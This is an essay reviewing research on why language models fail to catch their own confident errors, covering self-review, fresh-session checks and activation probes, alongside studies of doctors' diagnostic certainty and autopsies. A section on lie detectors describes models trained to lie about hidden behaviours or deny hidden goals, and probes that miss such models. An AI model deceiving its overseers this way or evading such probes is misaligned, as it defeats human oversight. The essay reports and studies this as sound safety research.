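The best evidence for self-correction comes from models trained to reason at length before answering. Tsui found that their blind spot was close to zero and sometimes negative, which means they corrected errors in their own turn slightly more often than errors in a user's message. In a small check by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 explicitly rejected the planted claim in every trial, whatever its label. Adding "Wait" gives ordinary models much of the same benefit. It raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy on Tsui's test sets from 57% to 90%, compared with 91% for R1.

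These errors were also planted, and reasoning models revise their own answers much less often. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five collections of maths problems in *First Try Matters*, counting everything after a model's first candidate answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and in most cases under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

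Many of the confirmed answers were right, so a high rate of confirmation isn't a fault in itself, and the change in accuracy is more informative. Reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and made up 17% to 48% of the text the models generated. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. When Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on examples with more reflection, almost all the improvement came from better first answers.

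This is compatible with Tsui's result. A reasoning model may notice and fix mistakes before it reaches its first candidate answer, and Kang and colleagues wouldn't count those fixes as reflection. The errors left in that answer are the ones the model's reasoning has already failed to catch.

Some structured methods do better than a simple second look. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compared several across nine models and seven question sets. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised average accuracy on maths problems from 75% to 82%. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy rose from 19% to 41%. I would be cautious about the GPQA gain, because guessing would score 25% on the usual four options. Some of the first answers may have been marked wrong for their format. Reflexion, which is designed to use outside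 tools, raised accuracy on school maths by 3 points with them and lowered it by 19 points without them. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, changed little on most tasks.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how many right answers a review makes wrong. In *SIRIS* (2026), thirteen models judged whether recommendations still held when the simulator behind them contained errors, and then reviewed their judgements. GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, corrected 31 choices and changed 10 from right to wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 from right to wrong, a net gain of two.

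### Do stronger models make more stubborn errors?

If better models catch their simple slips before answering, the errors they still make should be harder for them to fix. Li (2026) reported such a pattern in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* and called it the accuracy-correction paradox. Li gave three older models 500 of the more complex problems from a school maths collection, then asked each model to check the solutions it had got wrong.

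| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Fixed on review | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 30 | 5 (17%) | 6–35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 148 | 43 (29%) | 22–37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 168 | 45 (27%) | 20–34% |

Li suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. More of DeepSeek's mistakes were in setting up the problem or reasoning about it, while more of GPT-3.5's were in arithmetic, which is easier to recheck. However, the models classified their own errors, and a model that can't detect an error is unlikely to classify it reliably.

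The numbers are also so small that fixing three more errors would have brought DeepSeek's rate level with GPT-3.5's. The idea is plausible and agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that self-consistent errors don't become rarer as models get larger, but Li's data aren't enough to establish it. Even if it is right, DeepSeek is still far better overall, with 25 errors left after review compared with GPT-3.5's 123.

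### Review in a fresh session

Pasting a model's work into a new conversation is the simplest way to make it look like someone else's. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The model reviewed each piece once in the session that had produced it, twice in that session, or in a new session that contained only the finished work.

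Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported faults that match a planted error) with recall (the share of planted errors found). The fresh session scored 28.6%, one review in the original session 27.1%, and the repeated review 21.7%. The fresh session's score was significantly different, statistically, from the repeated review's but not from the single review's. Even the fresh session found only 27% of the planted errors.

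An earlier version of the paper claimed that reviewing in a fresh session had a clear advantage over a single review in the same session. Song withdrew that claim after finding that it rested on the first of three runs and that one same-session run had unreliable records. The model also wrote its reviews in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh one.

Results for natural errors are more favourable. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The researchers used the projects' own tests to determine which patches worked. When the model rated its patch in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to between 0.89 and 0.92 when the model rated the patch in the same conversation where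 it wrote it, mainly because it rated failing patches higher. Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference.

For patches by a different model, the AUROC was 0.99 wherever the review took place. This may help explain Song's weak result. Song planted the errors after the work was finished, so the reviewing model had not made them and would be less likely to judge them leniently in the original session.

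A fresh session therefore removes a bias with few extra tokens. Song puts a review at about 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 or more for a typical working session. A fresh session should help most when the work contains what the model needs to find the fault, as code does, because the model can trace through a patch again and see where it fails.

Checking an answer in a new prompt can't add a fact the model never learned or remove a misconception it learned as fact, and a trivia answer has no reasoning steps to retrace. In Tsui's tests, models corrected at most 10.8% of natural errors, even though these were presented as someone else's words. P(True), which also checks answers in a new prompt, did worse on self-consistent errors too.

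## Probes that read a model's internal activations

A probe uses the model's activations rather than its stated judgment, so it could in principle catch an error that the model would repeat and affirm every time. Tan and colleagues' probes held up better on self-consistent errors than semantic entropy or token probability did, which suggests that at least some of these errors produce different activations from correct answers.

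Two further studies seem to disagree about how much a probe can detect. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and reveal little about whether its answer is true. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Wang found that probes still separate correct from incorrect answers among those a model gives every time it is asked, where other signals do little better than chance.

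### One association, a true answer and a false one

A language model learns which names and facts tend to occur together in its training text. Barack Obama and Chicago occur together often, because he lived and worked there for years. This association helps a model complete "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" with "Chicago", which is true. It can also lead the model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is false, since he was born in Honolulu. (The example comes from Cheang and colleagues, whose true sentence has Obama studying in Chicago. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, so their true sentence is itself an error of this kind.)

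A model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston may still give Portland as her birthplace. That answer is also wrong, but it is a guess that depends little on her name.

A model recalls a fact about a person in roughly three steps. At the position of the person's name, the early layers gather what the model has learned about the person. Attention, the mechanism that lets one token draw on earlier ones, then carries this information to the end of the prompt, and the last layers turn it into an answer.

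Cheang and colleagues sorted models' errors by how heavily each answer depended on the name of the person it was about. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences about the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They then blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if this change was larger than the average change for right answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated.

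For each type of error, detectors were trained on 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, then tested on 200 new right answers and 200 new wrong ones. The AUROCs for Llama were as follows:

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
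| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Every detector was good at finding unassociated errors but poor at finding associated ones. In a separate analysis of thresholds, a cutoff of 0.5 caught 87% of unassociated errors while flagging about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, the same cutoff caught 60% and flagged 32% of correct answers, which would waste much of a reviewer's time.

Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed an error as associated if it depended on attention to the name, so a probe on that attention was bound to find associated errors similar to right answers. The activations at the name itself are better evidence because the model computes them before the step used for sorting. These activations were about as strong for associated errors as for right answers, and weaker for unassociated errors.

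Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline questions it would get wrong while still answering those it would get right, had the same difficulty. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions that led to such errors. It declined only 28% of those that led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of questions it had been getting right. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for new questions that led to them to only 33%.

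Associated errors, the type that probes miss, are more common in answers about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least viewed group, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most viewed group, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up about 29% of all errors. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated errors will make up more of the errors they see than the overall share of one in six.

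A second study, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), created such associations deliberately, which is stronger evidence that they cause the problem. It trained small models on biographies of 20,000 invented people and controlled how often a surname determined a fact such as the person's birth city. Some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information, but most failed when a surname determined the fact 90% of the time. Probes also got worse. Larger models, with up to a billion parameters, did not regain the ability to recall facts or decline questions about unknown people.

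Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on real text. They sorted trivia questions by how often the subject of the question and the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. As this overlap increased, errors by GPT-OSS-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model became harder to detect, and most detectors barely beat guessing on the questions with the most overlap. The cross-model probe uses a second model, which may help if that model hasn't learned the same association.

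### Confident errors about company filings

Wang tested three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on a different kind of question. Each model received an excerpt from a company's financial filing and had to calculate something from it, such as a change or a share of a total. Most of the evidence comes from FinQA, a collection of about 6,100 usable questions written by financial analysts. Each model reasoned step by step and gave a number. Wang then sampled eight more answers at a temperature of 0.7 and counted the original answer as confident if all eight matched it. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

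| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 64% | 19% |
| Unsure | 6% | 11% |

Nearly two thirds of Qwen's errors were therefore confident, and 23% of its confident answers were wrong. A reviewer who read every unsure answer would read 17% of the total and find only 37% of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate but was unsure more often. Of its answers, 5% were confident and wrong, and 35% were unsure and wrong.

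The probe averages the activations over all the answer's tokens, including the written reasoning, at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. It then takes a weighted sum of these averages. The next table gives AUROCs for confident FinQA answers only.

| Model | Probe on the answer | Probe before the answer | Best single output signal | Output signals combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.766 | 0.727 | 0.615 | 0.646 |
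| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.701 | 0.699 | 0.550 | 0.540 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.755 | 0.715 | 0.624 | 0.646 |

The output signals were P(True) and three versions of token probability. The last column compares the probe with a classifier that Wang trained on all four signals using the same marked answers. This comparison matters because, unlike the single signals, the probe learns from marked answers. The probe still led the classifier by 0.11 to 0.16.

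Results on a second collection, TAT-QA, were weaker. Each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors on it, and for two of the three models the probe's lead over the best output signal could have been due to chance. Across both collections, probes scored 0.68 to 0.77 on confident answers, and the best output signals scored 0.55 to 0.63.

In one of Wang's controls, the same kind of probe scored about 0.63 when trained on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. This copy had learned nothing, so the probe must have picked up surface features of the text that correlate with wrong answers. The probe's 0.70 on Llama should therefore be compared with about 0.63 rather than 0.5, which makes it a modest gain. The comparison is rough because the control used a pilot set of 800 questions and included unsure answers.

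Other checks ruled out simpler explanations. With shuffled marks, the probe scored about 0.5, the level expected by chance. Wang kept all questions about one document together, so no probe was tested on a document it had trained on. Some of the confident errors were refusals, such as a claim that the filing didn't contain the figure, but leaving them out changed the probe's lead over the best single output signal by only about 0.01.

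Probes lost this advantage when they were tested on the other collection. Training a probe on FinQA and testing it on TAT-QA, or the reverse, lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16. It then usually did worse than the output signals, even though both collections contain numerical questions about company reports. A company using such a probe would therefore need new marked answers for each kind of task. Marking takes little work when a program can compare numbers with a reference answer, but much more for legal advice or medical summaries.

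### What a reviewer gains

Wang also calculated how many errors a reviewer would find by reading the 20% of FinQA answers that each signal ranked as most suspect.

| Model | All errors, P(True) | All errors, probe | Confident errors, P(True) | Confident errors, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 45% | 23% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 38% | 7% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 44% | 22% | 33% |

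Of 1,000 answers from Qwen, about 300 would be wrong, including 190 confident errors. A reviewer who read the 200 answers with the worst probe scores would find about 135 errors, including 76 confident ones. Reading the 200 with the worst P(True) scores would instead find about 111, including 44 confident ones. The probe's gain is useful, but a reviewer using it would still miss about 114 confident errors.

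The probe also takes less compute than P(True). It reuses activations that the model computes anyway and adds one weighted sum per answer, whereas P(True) requires the model to process the question, the filing and the answer again. However, the company needs to run the model itself to access those activations.

### Why the two studies may differ

The results of Cheang and colleagues and of Wang are compatible, and closer than their conclusions suggest. Cheang and colleagues found that probes did much worse on associated errors than on unassociated ones, while Wang found that probes did better than output signals when both were tested on the same confident answers. On associated errors, Cheang and colleagues' best probe still beat token probability by 0.20 on Llama and 0.17 on Mistral, which is at least as large as the probe's lead in Wang's study. Cheang and colleagues didn't test P(True),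 which might have narrowed the gap.

The kind of error may explain some of the remaining difference between the two studies. A model recalls a false association in the same way as a true one, so the activations look much the same. In a question about a filing, the figures are in the prompt, and errors often come from using the wrong operation or sign. Such a miscalculation may leave activations that differ from those of a correct calculation. This is an inference from comparing the two studies, and neither tested it.

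Research on simple arithmetic supports the idea. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and trained probes on its activations just before it answered. The probes identified the first digit of the correct sum with over 90% accuracy, even though the model got half the sums in the set wrong. Other probes predicted whether the model's own first digit would be right, also with over 90% accuracy. The model apparently had at least partial information about the right answer and failed to use it, which a probe could detect. But this was a very small model doing three-digit addition.

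Wang's results give less support than one might expect, because the probe that read activations before the answer began already had most of the advantage. On Llama, reading the answer as well added almost nothing. The model had not yet written any of its calculation at that point, so the probe is unlikely to have detected traces of a wrong step. It had probably learned to recognise questions that the model tends to get wrong, which would also help explain why it transferred so badly to another collection of questions.

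Results by type of error support the same conclusion. On FinQA, Wang divided confident errors into those where the model had the right figures but calculated wrongly and those where it missed a figure it needed. The probe scored 0.70 to 0.74 on calculation errors and 0.66 to 0.76 on missed figures, so it was no better at finding the former. Its lead over the output signals was larger on calculation errors because those signals did worse on them.

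Longer reasoning gives more direct evidence against relying on a trace. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues took failed solutions to hard maths problems from two Qwen3 reasoning models and restarted the model from many points in each one to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In some solutions it could do so up to a particular step, perhaps a sign error, but almost never after that. In others it could still do so from every point they tested.

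For the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on right and wrong final answers rated 81% of the failures with a decisive bad step as at least 50% likely to be right, compared with only 47% of the failures that had remained recoverable. The probe therefore missed most of the errors for which tracing one wrong calculation would be most useful. Its overall AUROC was 0.81, not far above the 0.77 of a classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked.

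The activations may still have contained the information. Subhnil and colleagues trained a different probe on the same activations, using the success rates of the restarts, and it ranked failures with a decisive bad step as more suspect than recoverable ones. A better training method might therefore find more of these errors, but it would take more compute because the restarts require the model to generate many extra solutions.

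Even when a probe clearly detects a mistake, it may not show whether the final answer is wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong results in the middle of multi-step arithmetic problems. Probes detected these errors almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting whether the errors would make the final answer wrong. Some models recovered from a bad step and others didn't, but the probe's scores were similar in both cases.

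Another possible explanation is that probes use more than one kind of signal. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes one signal that depends on information passing from the question to the answer and another contained in the answer itself. Removing the question greatly changed a probe's predictions in cases that relied on the first signal but hardly changed them in cases that relied on the second. A probe using the first signal could miss an error caused by a false association, since false associations pass information from question to answer just as true ones do. A written calculation might contain more of the second signal than a person's name does, although nobody has tested this on Wang's questions.

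A probe can also stop tracking correctness as a conversation continues. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions, then applied it to later turns without retraining. When a user asked again and the model kept a wrong answer, the probe's estimate that the answer was right rose by 0.32 on average, on questions not used in training. The answer was still wrong, so the probe seemed to be tracking the model's persistence. Llama 3 8B showed a similar rise, but the result didn't hold reliably on four other models. A probe meant for use throughout a conversation therefore needs testing on later turns as well as first answers.

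### Detecting lies and detecting errors

Many probes that researchers describe as detecting dishonesty or deception have a different target from the probes above. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not they are true. This second definition depends on how the model represents its statement and not on the facts, which matter only for detecting errors.

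| | Model represents its statement as true | Model represents its statement as false |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement is true** | Honest right answer | Attempted lie that happens to be true |
| **Statement is false** | Sincere error, including endorsed errors | Lie |

A lie probe should flag every statement that the model represents as false, and an error probe should flag every statement that is actually false. Suppose a model represents the Battle of Waterloo as having taken place in France. If it follows an instruction to lie and answers "Belgium", a perfect lie probe should flag the answer even though it is true. The same probe should not flag a sincere answer of "France", which is false.

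Researchers train lie probes by comparing a model's activations under opposing instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a method that presents the same factual statements under two such instructions, one of which tells the model to be honest. In another method, a system prompt tells the model to be honest or deceptive before it answers questions about where cities are. A probe trained on such pairs learns what changes when a model departs from what it represents as true. In an endorsed error, the model represents the false answer as true, so the probe should classify it as honest.

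Hollinsworth and colleagues showed that a probe can distinguish lies from honest statements when a reviewer reading only the statements could not. They had two models with different hidden goals deny having a particular goal, which only one of them had. With the models' reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

Tests of lie detectors often exclude, by design, errors that the model believes. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built one test set using only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, because a correct answer is evidence that the model believes it. This is sensible for a test of lying, since a model can't lie about a fact it doesn't know. But a high score on the test provides no evidence about how the detector performs on questions that the model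 sincerely gets wrong. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticises earlier honesty benchmarks for the opposite problem of often treating a lack of knowledge as deception.

Lie detectors are also less accurate on some kinds of lies. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors, two of them probes and one based on output probabilities. Each detector's median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 on models told to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to lie about a hidden behaviour, where 0.5 is guessing. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that lie probes can also miss a model that believes its harmful behaviour is right.

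Some confident errors fall between these categories. Gemma 3 27B rejected about a third of its own wrong trivia answers on review, and the small Gemma in Sun and colleagues' experiment had partial information about sums it got wrong. A lie probe might fire on these errors if the model represents its answer as false when it gives it. Neither result shows that this happens, because a model might represent an answer as false only on review, and it can have information about the right answer without representing the one it gave as false.

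An error probe can catch endorsed errors because it is trained on marks from outside the model. It needs the model to process questions or answers of that kind in a recognisable way, but not to represent the answer as false. But if the people or reference answers behind the marks are wrong in the same way as the model, the probe will learn to treat that misconception as correct.

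## Doctors' certainty, second looks and autopsies

Doctors seldom put a number on how sure they are, but they use their certainty much as people use a model's confidence score, to decide whether a judgment needs checking. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis orders another test or asks a colleague, while one who feels sure starts treatment. Doctors who feel sure of a wrong diagnosis can therefore start treatment without anyone checking the diagnosis.

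Ashley Meyer, a cognitive psychologist at Baylor College of Medicine, and her colleagues (2013) measured how closely doctors' confidence follows their accuracy. Meyer explains in *Bold and Wrong*, from Harvard's teaching-hospital insurer CRICO, that many earlier researchers had tried to infer confidence from doctors' notes, whereas cognitive psychologists ask doctors directly how confident they are.

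The researchers gave 118 American general internists, who specialise in adult medicine, two easier and two harder written cases. Each case came in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results, and finally the definitive test. After each stage the doctors named up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence in them from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive test, they listed any further help they wanted, such as more tests, a second opinion, a referral or reference material.

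| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Average confidence (0–10) | 7.2 | 6.4 |

Doctors were about a tenth as accurate on the harder cases as on the easier ones, but their confidence was only 0.8 points lower. A hospital that asked for a second opinion whenever confidence fell below a fixed level would probably have treated the two kinds of case much alike.

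The size of the gap depends on the choice of cases, since there were only two of each kind and nearly all the doctors got the harder ones wrong. A rating of 6.4 out of 10 may not mean that a doctor expected to be right 64% of the time. And these averages don't show whether, on the same case, the doctors who got it wrong were less sure than those who got it right.

Meyer and colleagues also found that more confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests. Overconfidence can therefore do harm even when good checks are available, because doctors who feel sure may not ask for them. Suppose a second opinion would correct 80% of wrong diagnoses, but doctors ask for one in only 20% of the cases where they are confidently wrong. Second opinions would then correct 16% of those errors. Perfect second opinions would raise this to 20%, while asking for them twice as often would raise it to 32%.

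The evidence for this mechanism is only suggestive. Meyer's doctors did ask for more reference material on the harder cases, so they noticed some of the difficulty. The requests were also hypothetical. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* and found mixed results on whether less confident doctors seek more information. In one study, less confident hospital doctors ordered more tests, but in another, more confident doctors referred more patients to specialists.

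### Do doctors know when to ask for help?

Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005), in *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?*, gave long case summaries to senior medical students, residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) and experienced internists on the teaching staff. They measured confidence by asking participants how likely they would be to seek help with a diagnosis. They counted confidence as matching correctness if someone with the right diagnosis would not have sought help, or if someone without it would have.

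*You think the diagnosis is correct*, in Today's Hospitalist, gives the share of matches as 64% for experienced internists, 63% for residents and 78% for students. Some matches would occur by chance, so Friedman and colleagues also calculated kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 across all three groups.

Overconfidence accounted for 36% of the mismatches among the experienced internists and 41% among residents, or about 13% and 15% of all their cases. In the rest of the mismatches, the diagnosis was right but the doctor would have sought help anyway, which wastes time but is much less dangerous. The students' confidence matched their accuracy best, perhaps because they missed more diagnoses and knew it.

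Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, had 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States diagnose eight written cases, rate their confidence in each diagnosis and say whether they had wanted extra resources. Confidence was about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale for right diagnoses than for wrong ones, so it gave some indication of accuracy. But the residents wanted extra resources in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant.

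If residents had received help whenever they wanted it, they would have had help with 63% of all cases and 68% of their errors. Helping with the same number of cases at random would have covered 63% of the errors. The residents were somewhat less confident when they were wrong, but they were only slightly more likely to want help with those cases.

Experience doesn't reliably bring doctors' confidence into line with their accuracy. Aiyer and colleagues found 33 studies that compared the two, and these gave little evidence of good calibration at any level of experience. Some found overconfidence and others underconfidence. Experienced doctors did seem better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence to match. Most of the 77 studies in the review used written cases, where the right answer is known and no patient is at risk, and doctors may behave differently with real patients.

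### Taking a second look

A hospital could instead ask doctors to reconsider every diagnosis, whether or not they doubt it. Researchers at McMaster University in Canada tried this with 47 residents and 16 written cases. The residents first worked quickly and gave one diagnosis for each case. They then went through all the cases again and were told to reconsider the evidence carefully before confirming or changing each diagnosis. Nobody told them how to reflect or which diagnoses to change.

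The residents changed 60 of their 745 diagnoses, or 8%. Fully correct diagnoses rose from 309 to 322, and the average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2. All the residents took a second look, but they spent an average of 17 seconds on each case, compared with 97 seconds the first time.

The residents did have some sense of where their mistakes were. The diagnoses they changed had scored 0.64 on average, compared with 1.25 for those they kept. About nine in ten of the changed diagnoses had been at least partly wrong, so a supervisor could have used the changes as a fairly precise warning. But the residents changed only 28 of the 158 completely wrong diagnoses. Their new answers to those 28 averaged 0.50 out of 2, so at most seven, or about 4% of the 158, became fully correct.

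Similarly, when Gemma reviewed its own trivia answers, the ones it rejected were usually wrong, but it affirmed most of its errors. The residents may have missed their errors for a different reason, however. The McMaster researchers argue that residents who knew enough to diagnose a case had usually done so the first time, and that the others couldn't recognise their error without more knowledge. The researchers didn't ask for confidence ratings, so their results don't distinguish residents who felt sure from those who had doubts but no better diagnosis.

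Half the residents could reread the whole case on the second pass, while the others saw only the main complaint and a photograph. Those who could reread it changed more diagnoses but were no more accurate. Third-year residents changed 5% of their diagnoses and first-year residents 10%, although the third-years' initial diagnoses were not significantly more accurate.

In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022), 194 family doctors in England read a short description of a patient, gave a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. The doctors then received further findings that fitted the obvious diagnosis but could also point to others. When asked to reconsider, they changed their diagnosis 48% of the time.

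Each extra point of initial certainty multiplied the odds of changing the diagnosis by 0.80. If a doctor with a certainty of 5 had an even chance of changing the diagnosis, a doctor with a certainty of 9 would have a chance of about 29%. The new findings were ambiguous, so keeping the first diagnosis wasn't necessarily a mistake. But if the first diagnosis is wrong, a very certain doctor is less likely to abandon it after seeing new evidence.

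Other second looks have had small effects too. In *Think Twice*, doctors who returned to difficult cases raised their accuracy from 22% to 26%. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases and were as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as the reverse.

### Can feedback improve self-assessment?

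If doctors learned how often they were wrong, their confidence might become a better guide to when they need help. Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) tested this with 69 general practice residents in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*. Each resident diagnosed 12 cases and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. About half saw the correct diagnosis after every case, and the rest got no feedback.

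Feedback did not significantly improve calibration. The group that received it was a little less overconfident overall, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The doctors' average confidence in right and wrong diagnoses may explain why feedback didn't help more.

| | Right diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 6.49 | 5.30 | 1.19 |
| Feedback | 5.90 | 5.11 | 0.79 |

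Residents who saw their mistakes seem to have become more cautious about all their diagnoses, including the correct ones. Their ratings distinguished right diagnoses from wrong ones no better than the other group's, and if anything slightly worse.

Kuhn and colleagues note that the same kind of feedback did improve calibration in an earlier experiment by Nederhand and colleagues. The cases in that experiment were easy, though, so participants could have improved simply by learning that they were usually right and giving high confidence ratings throughout. Feedback that explains which features of a case should have raised doubts might do better, but Kuhn and colleagues didn't test that.

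### What autopsies reveal about certainty

Autopsies can reveal errors the doctors never suspected, because pathologists examine the body and don't rely on the doctor's reasoning. Autopsies come too late to help the patient, but they show how often doctors' certainty was justified.

Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, examined the records of patients who died in a medical intensive care unit over two years. They graded the certainty of each diagnosis made before death and, for 126 patients, compared the diagnosis with the autopsy findings. The table combines the paper's figures with those in their meeting abstract on the same patients, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001).

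| Certainty before death | Diagnosis fully confirmed | New finding, treatment probably unaffected | New finding that would probably have changed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.3% | 31.0% | 8.7% |
| Minor uncertainty | 40.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Major uncertainty | 34.2% | 55.3% | 10.5% |

The last column matters most because those patients might have lived if their diagnosis had been different. The rates are nearly the same at every level of certainty, and Podbregar and colleagues conclude that doctors' certainty could not predict the autopsy findings.

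That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The last column represents only 12 patients, with five, three and four in the three groups. Even if serious errors had been twice as common among the uncertain diagnoses, detecting the difference reliably would have taken more than 200 autopsies in each group. Certainty does seem to have tracked whether the autopsy fully confirmed the diagnosis. Podbregar and colleagues report no significant differences, but a simple test comparing full confirmation with all other outcomes, using the counts behind these percentages, gives a *p*-value of about 0.03. They also graded certainty from the records, so their grades may reflect the tests a patient had more than how sure the doctors felt.

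A popular account overstates the result in the other direction. ACEP Now's *Why physicians are overconfident and how we can overcome it* describes what appears to be this study as finding that diagnoses of the cause of death were incorrect 40% of the time. When doctors were completely certain, the autopsy did not fully confirm the diagnosis in 40% of patients. But most of those autopsies added a finding that probably wouldn't have changed the treatment, which doesn't mean the doctors had the cause of death wrong.

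A larger problem is that patients who receive an autopsy differ from those who don't. In Podbregar's unit, 126 of the 270 patients who died had one. They were younger, at 67 on average compared with 73 for the rest. Fifteen of them had a very uncertain diagnosis and no chronic disease, compared with one of the 144 patients without an autopsy.

Such selection can distort the measured error rate even among confident diagnoses. Suppose doctors are certain of their diagnoses for 1,000 patients who die, and 50 of those diagnoses, or 5%, are wrong. If something odd about the wrong cases means that 40% of them are autopsied but only 10% of the others are, pathologists will examine 20 wrong diagnoses and 95 right ones. The error rate among the autopsies will then be 17%. If families instead refuse autopsies more often when the diagnosis was wrong, the autopsies will understate the error rate.

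One group of hospital units tried to reduce this problem by requesting an autopsy for nearly every death. They obtained one for 65% of deaths, compared with their usual 30%. The autopsies failed to confirm 15% of all main diagnoses and 10% of those that the doctors had considered certain. The doctors also said which deaths they would normally have chosen for autopsy. Pathologists failed to confirm the main diagnosis in 15% of those cases and 14% of the others, so the doctors' choices were almost unrelated to error. Similarly, the confidence of Staal's residents gave some indication of whether they were right, but their requests for help gave very little.

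Another hospital department came closer to examining everyone, with autopsies for 383 of 400 consecutive deaths. Doctors there also made fewer errors when they were fairly certain. Cameron and McGoogan (1981) found a fairly close relationship between certainty and accuracy in 1,152 autopsies, but the main diagnosis was wrong in about a quarter of the cases doctors certified as "fairly certain". These studies suggest that diagnoses are somewhat more likely to be right when doctors are more certain, as is often true of a model's more confident answers, but that many certain diagnoses are still wrong.

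*The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine* explains that autopsy researchers usually use "class I" for a missed major diagnosis that would have changed the treatment and might have affected survival. The review highlights a 2003 meta-analysis by Shojania and colleagues, which found a median class I rate of 9% across studies and a fall of about a third per decade after adjusting for patient mix and autopsy rate. *Discrepancies between clinical and autopsy diagnosis*, another meta-analysis, found little improvement in the overall rate of disagreement since the 1960s. That adjustment may explain part of the difference, because doctors may reserve autopsies for harder cases as autopsies become rarer.

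### Auditing a random sample

The researchers who requested an autopsy for nearly every death proposed a cheaper version for routine use. Doctors would seek permission to autopsy an agreed share of deaths, say 20%, in addition to those they would normally choose. The same approach works for a model's confident answers. An auditor takes a random sample of the answers that nobody would otherwise check and finds out whether each is right.

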